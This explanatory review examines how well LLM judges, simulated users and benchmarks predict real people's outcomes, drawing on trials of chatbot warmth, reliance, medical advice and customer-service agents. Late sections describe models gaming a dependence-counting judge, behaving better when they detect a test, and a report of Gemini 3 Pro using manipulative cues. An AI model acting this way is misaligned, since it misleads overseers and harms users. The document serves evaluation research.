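To measure sadness, the researchers asked participants each week how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Other statements covered whether the AI understood them, whether they felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts, and whether they wished they could ask it about problems between sessions.

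Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones increased the sense of being understood by 10 points and sadness by 6. The effects on sharing personal thoughts and on wanting or using the AI's help were between 2 and 3 points. The MIT and OpenAI trial did not find an effect, but that is compatible with the effect on sadness here. If the answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, a 6-point difference would be 0.2 standard deviations, which is about the smallest effect that trial could reliably detect. Kirk and colleagues had about 800 people in each group they compared. The trials also used different models, questions and ways of changing the chatbot.

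Attachment rose with strength and then fell. Of the five strengths, 0.5 was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, the greatest tendency to see the AI as a friend and the strongest intention to seek AI companionship in future. All of these were lower at full strength.

The researchers compare this with the discomfort that people can feel around robots that look almost human. A chatbot that constantly displays emotion or claims to have lived through things may put people off. This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it. The researchers tested only five strengths, so they can't locate the peak precisely. Attachment might have been highest at a strength of 0.4 or 0.7.

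Kirk and colleagues used an LLM judge to compare the steered versions of Llama with commercial models. They found that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at a strength of 0.28, which is below the peak. If attachment to commercial models follows the same curve, making a typical one somewhat warmer would raise both its score and users' attachment. The score would correctly predict the direction of the change in attachment until the model passed the peak. Nobody knows whether other models follow the same curve, because every participant talked to Llama.

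The shape of the relationship also depends on the outcome measured. Participants' belief that AI is actually conscious rose linearly with the strength of the vector. A warmth score could therefore rank the five versions correctly by their effect on that belief but not by their effect on attachment.

### A straight line through three strengths

The following numbers for strengths 0, 0.5 and 1 are invented, but they follow the pattern Kirk and colleagues found. The judge's score rises by 1.2 points for each 0.5 increase in strength, which is close to the measured rise.

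| | Strength 0 | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score for relationship-seeking (1 to 10) | 5.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| How engaging users find it, first day (0 to 100) | 62 | 70 | 66 |
| How engaging users find it, last day | 63 | 67 | 62 |
| Sadness at losing contact, first week (0 to 100) | 40 | 43 | 41 |
| Sadness at losing contact, fourth week | 44 | 50 | 46 |

Suppose that a developer has run user studies on strengths 0 and 0.5 only. Sadness in the fourth week rose by 6 points as the judge's score rose by 1.2, which is 5 points of sadness for each point of score. For strength 1, a straight line predicts

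44 + 5 × (7.4 − 5.0) = 56.

The true figure is 46. The developer would conclude that people are saddest to lose contact with the warmest version, when it actually ranks second.

The error is more serious if the developer has already released the warmest version and wants to reduce attachment. Lowering the strength from 1 to 0.5 cuts the judge's score by 1.2 points, so the line predicts 6 points less sadness, but sadness rises by 4 points. The developer would report an improvement on the automated test after making the problem worse.

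A more accurate judge would not help, because the judge's scores in this example already measure each version's warmth exactly. The developer could avoid the mistake by testing enough versions on people to see the bend, then fitting a curve instead of a line. The curve would still be unreliable for versions warmer than any tested.

First-day ratings mislead in a different way. Users initially rate strength 0.5 the most engaging, 8 points above strength 0, so a developer who relied on these ratings would release it. By the last day, its lead has halved to 4 points, while the difference in sadness has doubled from 3 points to 6. The developer would have released the version that people will find hardest to give up, for an advantage that is mostly temporary or small.

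In this example, the first-day ratings put the three versions in the right order for later sadness. Similarly, in the real trial, the most engaging strength also produced the most attachment. A high first rating could therefore be a warning that people will become attached, although developers normally treat it as a success. The ratings would not work for monitoring attachment over time, because they fell for the warm versions while sadness rose.

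### Liking less and wanting more

The changes over time in the real trial were small from one session to the next. Ratings of how engaging the warm versions were fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Over the 19 sessions after the first one, the gap closed by

19 × (0.17 + 0.19) = 6.8 points,

which accounts for the fall from 11 points to 4. People did not simply get tired of talking to a chatbot, because those with a cold version came to like it more. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between warm and cold versions, and the comparison between them did not change over the month. A developer could reasonably use an early rating to estimate how helpful people will find these versions a month later, but not how engaging.

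Kirk and colleagues interpret the results using a distinction from addiction research between *liking*, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and *wanting*, the desire to continue or repeat it. The two usually go together, but people can come to want something more while enjoying it less. In the trial, sadness rose faster with warmer versions, while the feeling of being understood declined.

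Liking and wanting both increased for 45 percent of participants and both decreased for 18 percent. Another 14 percent liked the AI more but wanted it less. The remaining 23 percent wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of developing dependence. They estimate that one additional person fell into this last group for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one. The estimate was one additional person for every 11 when they compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version to people who discussed politics with a cold one.

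These figures probably overstate how many people were becoming seriously dependent. The researchers classified people by the direction of each trend, so a very slight rise in sadness counted the same as a large one. Most of the average rise came in the final week, and some regret at the end of a month-long routine is normal. The difference between the warm and cold versions is still informative, because people were randomly assigned to them and both groups faced the same ending.

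Short-term mood was no better than enjoyment at predicting longer-term effects. The warm versions raised mood after conversations by 2.5 points, but this gain also shrank over the month. Their estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations. An interval this narrow is much stronger evidence of little or no effect than a non-significant result in a small trial.

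The researchers also randomly assigned what people talked about. In the first session, people who discussed their emotions or personal lives liked the chatbot more than those who discussed UK politics, by 3.9 points. After four weeks, their emotional health was worse than that of the politics group, by 0.06 standard deviations. This effect is very small, but a developer who relied on the first ratings would have got its direction wrong. The emotional conversations may not have done harm, because people who discussed emotions for a month had about the same emotional health as people who had only one session, while those who discussed politics had better emotional health. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations may have replaced something more beneficial, but this explanation rests on the non-random comparison between their two trials.

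Half of the participants used a version that could remember earlier conversations, and they noticed this easily. Memory mostly made no difference to the outcomes, though a developer might have expected it to increase attachment. A test that counted references to past conversations would have shown a large difference between the versions, despite the small effect on people.

### Tests of emotional reliance before release

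Neither trial shows whether OpenAI's Emotional Reliance test predicts dependence, since OpenAI introduced the test after both had finished.

The trials suggest caution about treating OpenAI's 80 percent reduction as a fall in dependence. The engaging voice produced more emotional cues without a detectable effect on dependence, and the warmest version of Llama produced less attachment than a milder one. OpenAI's test may avoid the second problem because it checks for replies that break a policy on unhealthy dependence, not for warmth in general. For example, a policy could allow a chatbot to be friendly but prohibit it from discouraging users from seeing their friends. Researchers could measure whether violations of such a policy track attachment better than a warmth score does.

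A researcher could start cheaply with the versions that people have already used, because the outcomes have been measured and no new participants would be needed. The researcher could run the Emotional Reliance conversations on the five versions of Llama and count the prohibited replies at each strength. If the count peaked at 0.5, it would match the pattern of attachment in the trial. If it kept rising up to full strength, it would have the same fault as the warmth score, at least for this outcome. The researcher could do the same with the engaging and neutral voices if OpenAI still has the models and instructions.

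A match would be encouraging, but it would cover only changes in warmth on one fairly old model. A failure would be easier to interpret, because it would show that a developer could make a change that lowers the test score but increases attachment.

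## Simulated users compared with real people making decisions

Emotional dependence takes weeks to develop, but people make many decisions with a chatbot in minutes. Researchers can therefore give the same decision to people and simulated users and compare the results. They have done this for accepting an AI's answer, deciding what to do about symptoms, and getting help from a customer service agent. In persuasion tests, simulated users mainly react to arguments, but in the medical and customer service tests they must also choose what to tell the AI, and they choose very differently from real people.

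### Levels, rankings and effects

Suppose people accept 80 percent of a chatbot's answers when it sounds certain and 40 percent when it sounds unsure. One simulated user accepts 50 and 10 percent. Both *levels* are 30 points too low, but the *effect* of sounding certain is 40 points, the same as for people. A second simulated user accepts 62 and 58 percent. Its levels are off by only 18 points, but the effect is only 4 points. Both simulated users get the *ranking* right, since they accept more answers when the chatbot sounds certain.

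A developer who wants to know how many users will act on a wrong answer needs more than a ranking of versions. A ranking may be enough to choose between two versions, but if the safer one is also less useful, the developer needs to know how much safer it is.

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 language models predict levels, in this case the share of a group of people who chose each answer to a question. The questions came from 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas and opinion surveys. A score of 0 means a model's predictions were no better than dividing people equally among the answers, and 100 means they were perfect. For example, if 80 percent of people chose one of two answers and a model predicted 62 percent, the model would be off by 18 points and an even split by 30, for a score of roughly 40. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models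 scored below zero. Larger models generally did better, so newer ones may have improved, but a higher score would only show that they predict levels better.

Effects need a separate test. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, used real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, in which the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Simulated users read each conversation up to that point and wrote the next message. An LLM judge then labelled whether the real and simulated messages objected to what the chatbot had written:

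| | Objected after a challenge | Objected after an endorsement | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |

The rows cover slightly different sets of conversations, and Claude Opus 5.5's covers only about 200, but the figures for real users were similar in each set. Claude Opus 5.5 objected about twice as often as real users, so its overall rate was further from theirs than GPT-6 Luna's was. However, Claude Opus 5.5 objected more often after the chatbot challenged it, while GPT-6 Luna objected equally often whether or not the chatbot agreed with it.

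GPT-6 Luna mostly objected to mistakes. When the chatbot endorsed a belief that the LLM judge considered false, GPT-6 Luna objected 58 percent of the time, even though it was playing the person who held that belief. Real users objected 12 percent of the time. A sycophancy test with a simulated user like this would not show whether the model gives in to a user who is wrong, because the simulated user objects mainly when the model is wrong.

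The size of GPT-6 Luna's error is uncertain. The model often responded to a challenge by writing that the chatbot had misunderstood its request. Huang estimates that about half of these messages were objections, which would reduce the error from 12 points to between 5 and 8. The error was almost zero when measured with one of two alternative judges. The study also didn't randomise which users the chatbot challenged. Its results are still a good reason to check each simulated user for the particular effect a developer wants to measure.

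### Accepting an answer or looking it up

In the *Rel-A.I.* task (pronounced "rely"; Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), participants see a trivia question and the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's...". The task hides the answer itself so that participants have to go by the wording. They can either rely on the AI or look the answer up later. They gain points for relying on a correct answer, lose points for relying on a wrong one, and get nothing for looking it up. The points do not affect their pay.

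The task records what people do, which can differ from what they think of the AI. When the researchers added greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" to half of an AI's replies, ratings of its warmth rose by 33 percent, but reliance on it rose by less than 2 percent. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had already warned in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* that simplified tasks and people's own ratings can mislead researchers who evaluate AI systems that explain themselves.

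In another of the Rel-A.I. experiments, 50 people answered questions on college mathematics, abstract algebra, philosophy, world religion and law. Wang and Hu (2026) repeated this experiment in October 2026 with open-weight language models in place of the people, in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* In their more careful method, the model chose between options A and B, one meaning "rely" and the other "look it up", and they recorded the probability it gave to each letter. They asked every question twice with the letters swapped, because a model may give one letter a higher probability whatever it stands for. Swapping the letters changed the reliance rates by 4 to 8 points on average.

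The results for two subjects and two of the four models illustrate the errors:

| Subject and certainty of the AI's wording | People relied | Qwen 72B | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, strong | 90.1% | 55.2% | 43.2% |
| Mathematics, moderate | 58.5% | 48.8% | 35.0% |
| Mathematics, weak | 14.6% | 0.9% | 13.5% |
| Law, strong | 83.3% | 1.8% | 33.4% |
| Law, moderate | 49.6% | 0.3% | 23.7% |
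| Law, weak | 7.3% | 0.0% | 7.3% |

Across all 15 combinations of subject and certainty, Mistral Small's reliance rates differed from people's by 22.5 points on average, the smallest error of the four. To measure errors in effects, Wang and Hu compared every pair of subjects at each level of certainty, which gave 30 differences. Mistral Small's differences were off from people's by 8.3 points on average.

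That is worse than using no simulation and assuming that the subject makes no difference. This assumption would have been off by an average of 4.6 points, the average size of the differences among people. If each choice was independent, repeating the experiment with 50 new people would produce differences that were about 3.5 points away from the original ones by chance alone.

Qwen 72B ranked the 15 combinations of wording and subject much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but its rates of reliance were off by 30.9 points and its differences between subjects by 19.6. The ranking was easy to get right because the AI's wording affected people far more than the subject did. They relied on strongly worded answers about 77 points more often than on weakly worded ones. A rule that uses only the wording achieves a correlation of 0.94, so Qwen 72B's 0.87 is little evidence that it can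 predict the effect of the subject. Like people, it relied on the AI more in mathematics than in law, but with strong wording the difference was 53 points for Qwen 72B and 7 for people.

A low error in effects can be just as misleading. In a simpler version of the experiment, the smallest model tested chose to look up every answer, so it showed no differences between subjects. Its error was 4.6 points, lower than Mistral Small's, but it would be useless for predicting anyone's decisions.

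Making the simulated users more varied did not reliably help either. When Wang and Hu gave the model Phi 3.5 mini different personas, such as people who habitually check answers, its error in levels fell from 37.8 points to 20.0, but its error in differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2. A developer who looked only at the levels would have concluded that the personas improved the simulation.

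Wang and Hu also tested what the models were reacting to. In the original experiment, the AI's stated speciality always matched the question, so a law agent answered questions about law. They instead paired every question with each of the five specialities. For strongly worded answers, Mistral Small relied on mathematics and law agents almost equally on average across all questions, but it relied on an agent 13.3 points more often when the speciality matched the question. People might do the same, but no human experiment has separated the speciality from the question in this way.

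The original study had only 50 people, so its results are too imprecise to distinguish a good simulation from an excellent one. Eight of the 30 differences between subjects were clearly different from zero, and all eight compared mathematics or algebra with one of the other three subjects. Wang and Hu also had no record of individual participants' choices. These problems probably don't explain errors as large as 8.3 and 19.6 points, but validating a better simulation would require a larger study.

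The models were also fairly old. The largest had 72 billion parameters, and the researchers tested none of the leading commercial models, which might do better. The results support using some of the tested models to check whether more certain wording increases reliance, though a developer could have guessed that it does. They don't support using the models to estimate how often people rely on an answer or how much the subject affects reliance.

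### Deciding what to do about symptoms

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of this last group, the control, used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, often the National Health Service's. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios, such as a sudden bleed around the brain, and responded as if the symptoms were their own. They chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they based that choice on.

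Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models and replaced the participants with simulated patients:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
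| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 1.76 times the odds of people using the models | no detectable difference from people using the models |

The models contained enough information to help, but people who used them were less likely to name a relevant condition than people who didn't. A developer who had tested the models alone would have expected a large benefit.

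The simulated patients would have led to the same mistake. An odds ratio of 1.76 means that at most about 48 percent of the control group's answers included a relevant condition, compared with 60.7 percent for the simulated patients. A developer comparing these two figures would have concluded that the models helped people identify what was wrong, but the randomised comparison showed the opposite.

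When people described the symptoms themselves, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, people began by giving only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person added more symptoms later.

People then often failed to recognise the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were relevant. Of the conditions that people finally named, 39 percent were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

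The simulated patients reproduced a little over half of the drop from the models alone to people using them. GPT-4o played all of these patients. It was instructed to use everyday language and act like someone without medical knowledge, but its own medical knowledge may still have helped it choose which symptoms to mention or recognise the right condition when the other model named it. A similar problem could explain why GPT-6 Luna tended to correct the beliefs it was supposed to simulate.

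A simulation that overestimates everyone's success could still be useful if it identified which scenarios people find hardest. Simulated patients' scores for choosing the level of care were only weakly related to people's scores. With GPT-4o, a 30-point difference between two scenarios in simulated patients' scores predicted a difference of about 10 points in people's scores, and the relationship was weaker or less certain with the other two models. Scores for naming a condition showed no relationship. The simulated patients also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

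Exam questions were no better at predicting how well people did with the models. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60 percent pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to the results of the people using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on questions about a condition while fewer than 20 percent of people using it gave the right answer.

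The participants were not ill and received only £2.25, so they may have taken less care than someone with a real headache. But the same was true of the control group, which did better at naming conditions. A more serious limitation is that the researchers collected their data in autumn 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The study didn't test today's models, but it shows that a good result without real users isn't enough to predict how a model will do with them.

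High exam scores and accurate answers from the model alone are evidence that it has medical knowledge, which a medical assistant needs. A developer could also use simulated patients to find conversations in which the model misses an obvious question. None of these tests is evidence that the model helps the public, and none identifies which scenarios people will struggle with. Simulated patients might still be useful for choosing between two models, since three models are too few to test that.

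### Getting help from a customer service agent

τ-bench (tau-bench) is a widely used test of AI agents, models that take actions with software tools. A simulated customer has instructions, such as to return one item and change the address for another. The agent talks to the customer, looks up records and makes changes. A program then checks whether the database is in the right state. Success depends on both the agent and the customer, so replacing the simulated customer with a person shows how much the simulation affects the result. It measures how well the agent served people, not how it changed them.

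In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. They chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, so that its success rate in simulation averaged 50 percent. With people in the US, it succeeded 45.2 percent of the time. The two rates differed by an average of 15.1 points at each level of difficulty, but these errors partly cancelled out in the overall rate. Tasks that had always failed in simulation succeeded with people 30.8 percent of the time, while tasks that had succeeded 60 percent of the time in simulation succeeded with people only 39 percent of the time.

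Some of this error would have appeared even with perfect simulated customers, because the researchers used the same five runs both to grade the tasks and to make the comparison. A task that normally succeeds 20 percent of the time will fail all five runs about one time in three. It would then look impossible in the simulation and seem to do better with people. Tasks that succeeded unusually often by chance in the simulation would seem to do worse with people. The 15.1 points therefore overstate how poorly the simulated customer represented people.

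This problem can't explain the differences between groups of people, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results. The table shows adults aged 18 to 34:

| Group | Agent's success rate | Average error of the simulation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
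| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

Success rates did not differ by a statistically significant amount between countries, but they did between the two American groups when Seshadri and colleagues included all ages and adjusted for factors such as education and experience with AI. The agent succeeded on 50.6 percent of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 percentage points, though one of those groups had only 22 people. The researchers recruited white participants for the first dialect and Black participants for the second, so the study can't show whether dialect itself caused the gap. Whatever the cause, a developer who used one simulated customer would have had only a single success rate, which would not have shown that the agent worked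 less well for some people.

An agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent could therefore appear to improve by about 9 points only because a developer had changed the model playing the customer.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison. In it, 451 people completed all 165 airline and retail tasks, with three people for each task, and 31 simulated customers were tested on the same tasks. A GPT-5.2 agent served both groups. It succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8 percent, and lower with four models trained specifically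 to imitate people. The researchers attribute the lower rates to those models' trouble following the instructions, not to more realistic behaviour.

Simulated customers made the agent's job easier by volunteering information. A simulated customer might open with a full name, email address, order number and date, while a person might mention only a return and a first name. The agent then has to work out what is missing and ask for it, so the simulation leaves out part of what makes customer service difficult. The simulated customers were also more polite and less likely to complain. The table compares one of them with people, as a share of their messages:

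| Kind of message | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Tries a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated customers were about twice as likely as people to use polite phrases. They read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged the agent responsible for 49 percent of the failures with simulated customers but only 24 percent of those with people. With people, the customer was usually at fault, for example by misunderstanding the task or completing only part of it. A developer who fixed the agent's mistakes in simulated conversations might therefore miss the misunderstandings that cause most failures in practice.

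In the WildChat conversations, most simulated users objected more than people did, so a developer can't fix every simulation by making its users more argumentative. Whether simulated users object more or less than people may depend on what there is to object to. A language model may be quick to correct a factual error but slow to complain that a fee is unfair.

Simulated users that behave more like people do not always produce results closer to those of real users. GPT-4o wrote very differently from people, but when Zhou, Sun and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o as the user differed from its success rate with people by 9.6 points on average. The equivalent difference between two groups of people was 8.1 points. GPT-5.1 seemed more like a person overall, but the agent's success rate with it differed from the rate with people by 17.2 points.

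In a small experiment on 50 tasks, the researchers rewrote the instructions for GPT-5 mini to make it act more like the people they had studied. Some of its behavior became more realistic, but the error in the agent's success rate grew from 18 points to 29. A developer who wants to predict success rates should therefore check them directly instead of judging the simulation by how natural its messages sound.

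Simulated customers were also poor at rating the service. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. The results from the program that checks the database often differed from people's judgments too. People judged 71 percent of the tasks it marked as failures to be successful, and 33 percent of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. Customers can't see the database, so some may have been wrong about whether their request had gone through, but their answers are still better evidence of their satisfaction than the program's results.

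### Early screening and repeated comparisons

The best argument for simulated users is that a developer can repeat the same test on every version of a system. Thousands of simulated conversations can also cover situations that would rarely come up in a small user study. Zhou, Sun and colleagues accept this argument despite their results, and recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then testing them with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

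As with an LLM judge's mistakes, errors in simulated success rates matter little for comparing agents if they are the same for every agent, but they may not be. Suppose one agent is good at asking for missing information and succeeds with real people 65 percent of the time, while another is not and succeeds 55 percent of the time. If simulated customers provide all the information at the start, both agents might succeed 75 percent of the time, and the simulation would hide the difference that matters most to people.

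These two studies don't show how often this happens, because each measured people's results with only one agent. They show that simulated customers can get levels wrong, but they neither support nor rule out using simulated customers to rank agents. Huang cites some encouraging evidence from an experiment on personalised models by Kirk and others, in which simulated copies of the participants responded to changes in much the same way as the participants did.

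A simulation doesn't have to match real users as closely to be useful for early screening. If an agent cancels the wrong order for a polite, well-informed simulated customer, the developer has found a real fault and can fix it without running a user study. Low scores are a less reliable reason to abandon an agent or a feature, since people succeeded with nearly a third of the tasks that had always failed in the simulation. A high score shows that the agent can serve that simulated customer. Simulating the customer with several different models would show whether the score depends on the model, although all of them might volunteer too much information.

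The check with people doesn't have to be very large. Testing two agents with people at the scale of the 165-task study would take roughly 500 conversations for each agent. If both succeeded about 64 percent of the time, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 6 points. That is enough to detect the 10-point difference in the example above, but not a 2-point difference.

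## Using a validated proxy on a new model, population or task

A check with people shows how well a proxy works for the systems, users and tasks in that check. Developers usually want to use the proxy on something else, such as next month's model, users in another country or a chatbot for teenagers. Using a proxy outside the setting where researchers validated it is called *transfer*, and it requires three things. The score must still measure the same behaviour, the behaviour must still affect people in the same way, and the mix of people and situations must either stay the same or change in a way the developer can measure.

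The meaning of a score can change even if the chatbot stays the same. For example, the same replies might get different scores after a developer switches to a newer judge or rewords its instructions. Schultzberg gives a formula for how much random drift like this weakens the link between score effects and outcome effects. If the judge's scale typically varied by 20 percent between changes, the R² of 0.6 in his customer-support example would fall only to about 0.58. Drift does more damage when it coincides with one kind of change, such as a new model whose style the judge marks down, because it can then make the link look stronger or weaker than it is.

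The behaviour's effect on people can change even if the judge scores the behaviour perfectly. "I missed you" may mean little to a user when it comes from a chatbot that forgets every conversation and much more from one that remembers the user's birthday, but a judge would give both replies the same score.

The mix of people and topics matters because an AI system's effects can vary with both. For instance, Gemini influenced financial choices more than health choices, and a customer service agent worked less well for speakers of one American dialect than for speakers of another.

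### When a result carries over

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers can apply an effect measured in one population to another in which they can't run an experiment. They call this *transportability*. In their first example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can take the effect for each age group from Los Angeles and average these effects using New York's ages:

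effect in the new population = sum over groups of (effect within the group × the group's share of the new population).

This method is called *reweighting*. Formally, it requires that once researchers know a person's treatment and age group, knowing the person's city doesn't help predict the outcome. Age must therefore account for every difference between the cities that changes how well the treatment works. Researchers need some knowledge of causes to judge whether it does, because the data alone aren't enough. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

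Suppose that a developer validates a count of dependence-encouraging replies with two groups of users. Among people who use the chatbot for company, each extra point on the count adds 0.4 points to their dependence. Among people who use it for work, an extra point adds nothing. In the validation study, 80 percent of participants want company and 20 percent want help with work. If a new version raises the count equally for everyone, the average effect per point is

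0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.32.

The developer then sells the chatbot to offices, where the shares are the other way round:

0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.08.

The developer would expect a revision that lowers the count by 5 points to reduce average dependence by 1.6 points, but the actual reduction would be only 0.4. The proxy works exactly as before within each group. A developer who knows both groups' effects and the new shares can calculate the 0.08 figure without another study.

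Reweighting fails if the developer recorded only the overall figure of 0.32. Effects of 0.3 for company and 0.4 for work would have produced the same figure, but in the offices the average would then be

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.38,

almost five times as large as 0.08. It also fails if nobody studied one of the groups. Suppose that 20 percent of the new users are adults who want company, 50 percent are adults at work and 30 percent are teenagers, who were absent from the validation study. The average effect is now 0.08 plus 0.3 times the effect on teenagers. If that effect could be anything from 0 to 0.8, the average could be anything from 0.08 to 0.32.

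Even when the study included every group, reweighting makes the estimate less precise. If only 80 of 400 participants used the chatbot for work, the estimate for the offices depends mainly on those 80. With equal variation in both groups, the margin of error would be about 1.8 times as wide as for the original mix.

### Choosing the right groups

Reweighting people by the wrong characteristic can introduce an error. In Pearl and Bareinboim's second example, age affects how people respond to the treatment, but the researchers have recorded only language skills, which are correlated with age. Language skills differ between the two cities. If this is because New Yorkers are older, the average effect will differ too. But if both cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers learn the skills younger, the average effect is the same in both, and reweighting by skill would make the estimate wrong.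 The recorded data could look identical in the two cases.

A chatbot developer could make this mistake by reweighting a validation study's results to match the hours of use in an office. The heaviest users in the study may be mostly lonely people, while the heaviest users in the office may be the people with the most emails to write. The developer would then be applying an effect measured among lonely people to busy ones.

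Developers have more control over tasks than over users. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes Manning and Horton's method of defining every scenario they want to cover, then randomly choosing which ones to check against people. A developer could list 500 combinations of topic and user goal, compare the proxy with people's outcomes on a random 50, and estimate how well it works across all 500, with a margin of error. The estimate would not apply to a topic missing from the list.

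### When developers train on the proxy

In Pearl and Bareinboim's third example, a long trial shows that cholesterol is a good surrogate for heart disease. Drug companies then rush to sell products that lower cholesterol directly, so the surrogate's success changes the population. Researchers can still predict a drug's effect in the new population if the only difference is how people's cholesterol responds to the drug. They measure the new cholesterol levels and combine them with the old results for patients at each level. This works only if patients with the same treatment and cholesterol level have the same risk as before.

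The same applies when a developer trains a model to lower its count of dependence-encouraging replies, or keeps whichever of many versions has the lowest count. If the model only writes fewer of these replies, the developer can recount them and use the old link between the count and users' dependence. But training rewards anything that lowers the count, so the model might stop writing "please come back tomorrow", which the judge flags, and start writing "I'll be here at nine, like always", which it doesn't. The count would fall while users became just as dependent. Reweighting can't correct for this, because the old link would no longer hold within any group.

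Selection alone can create a smaller version of the problem. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions, and each score has a standard error of 1 point. The best score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. Retesting the winner on fresh prompts removes this error, but it does not help if the winner behaves in a way that reliably raises the judge's scores without helping users.

Two of the experiments with people show that raising a score does not always raise the outcome it is used to predict. When Hackenburg and colleagues chose replies by their predicted persuasiveness, this made the replies of two Llama models more persuasive but had no detectable effect for three OpenAI models. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmth score kept rising after users' attachment had begun to fall. Neither study trained a model to lower a safety score, so they don't show how often this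 happens when developers train models to do well on safety tests.

### When a model behaves differently in tests

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it does with users. Suppose the old version of a chatbot encourages dependence in 10 percent of its replies, both in tests and with users. The new version does so in 5 percent of replies when it detects a test and in 20 percent otherwise. The new version scores better on the automated test, although it encourages dependence twice as often with users. Reweighting the test conversations would not correct this, because they all show how the model behaves when it detects a test.

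Simulated users give a model plenty of clues that it is being tested, such as the long, polite messages GPT-4o wrote when it played a customer. Gemini 3 Pro used more manipulative cues with simulated users than with people. This is weak evidence that it recognised a test, because a model trying to look good would have used fewer.

Models that simulate participants can also recognise a test. If a model's training data included an experiment's text and results, the model may repeat the published finding instead of predicting what people would do. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 comparisons between language models and human participants, only one of which tested the models on new scenarios and compared their predictions with people's. Hiding the experiment's design from a simulated participant doesn't fully solve the problem. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson,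 Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) cites research suggesting that a model may miss the point of a treatment if the researcher hides the design, and overreact to the treatment if the researcher reveals the design.

A developer can look for such differences by running the same judge on a random sample of real conversations and comparing the rates with those in the test. A large gap would mean that the test conversations do not represent ordinary use, whether or not the model recognised them as tests.

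### Correcting many cheap scores with a few people

One remedy is to stop asking the proxy to replace people and use it to make a small user study more precise. In *prediction-powered inference*, a researcher measures the outcome and the proxy in a small group of people, and the proxy alone in a much larger sample. The estimated average outcome is

average outcome in the small group − λ × (average score in the small group − average score in the large sample),

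where λ is a weight that the researcher chooses.

Suppose that 400 participants in a user study have an average dependence of 30 out of 100. Their average proxy score is 34, while 50,000 other users of the same version average 31. The study seems by chance to have recruited people who are somewhat more prone to dependence. With a λ of 0.5, the corrected estimate is

30 − 0.5 × (34 − 31) = 28.5.

The proxy's bias doesn't affect the difference between the two averages here. If the judge scored everyone 10 points too high, both averages would rise by 10 and the difference would still be 3.

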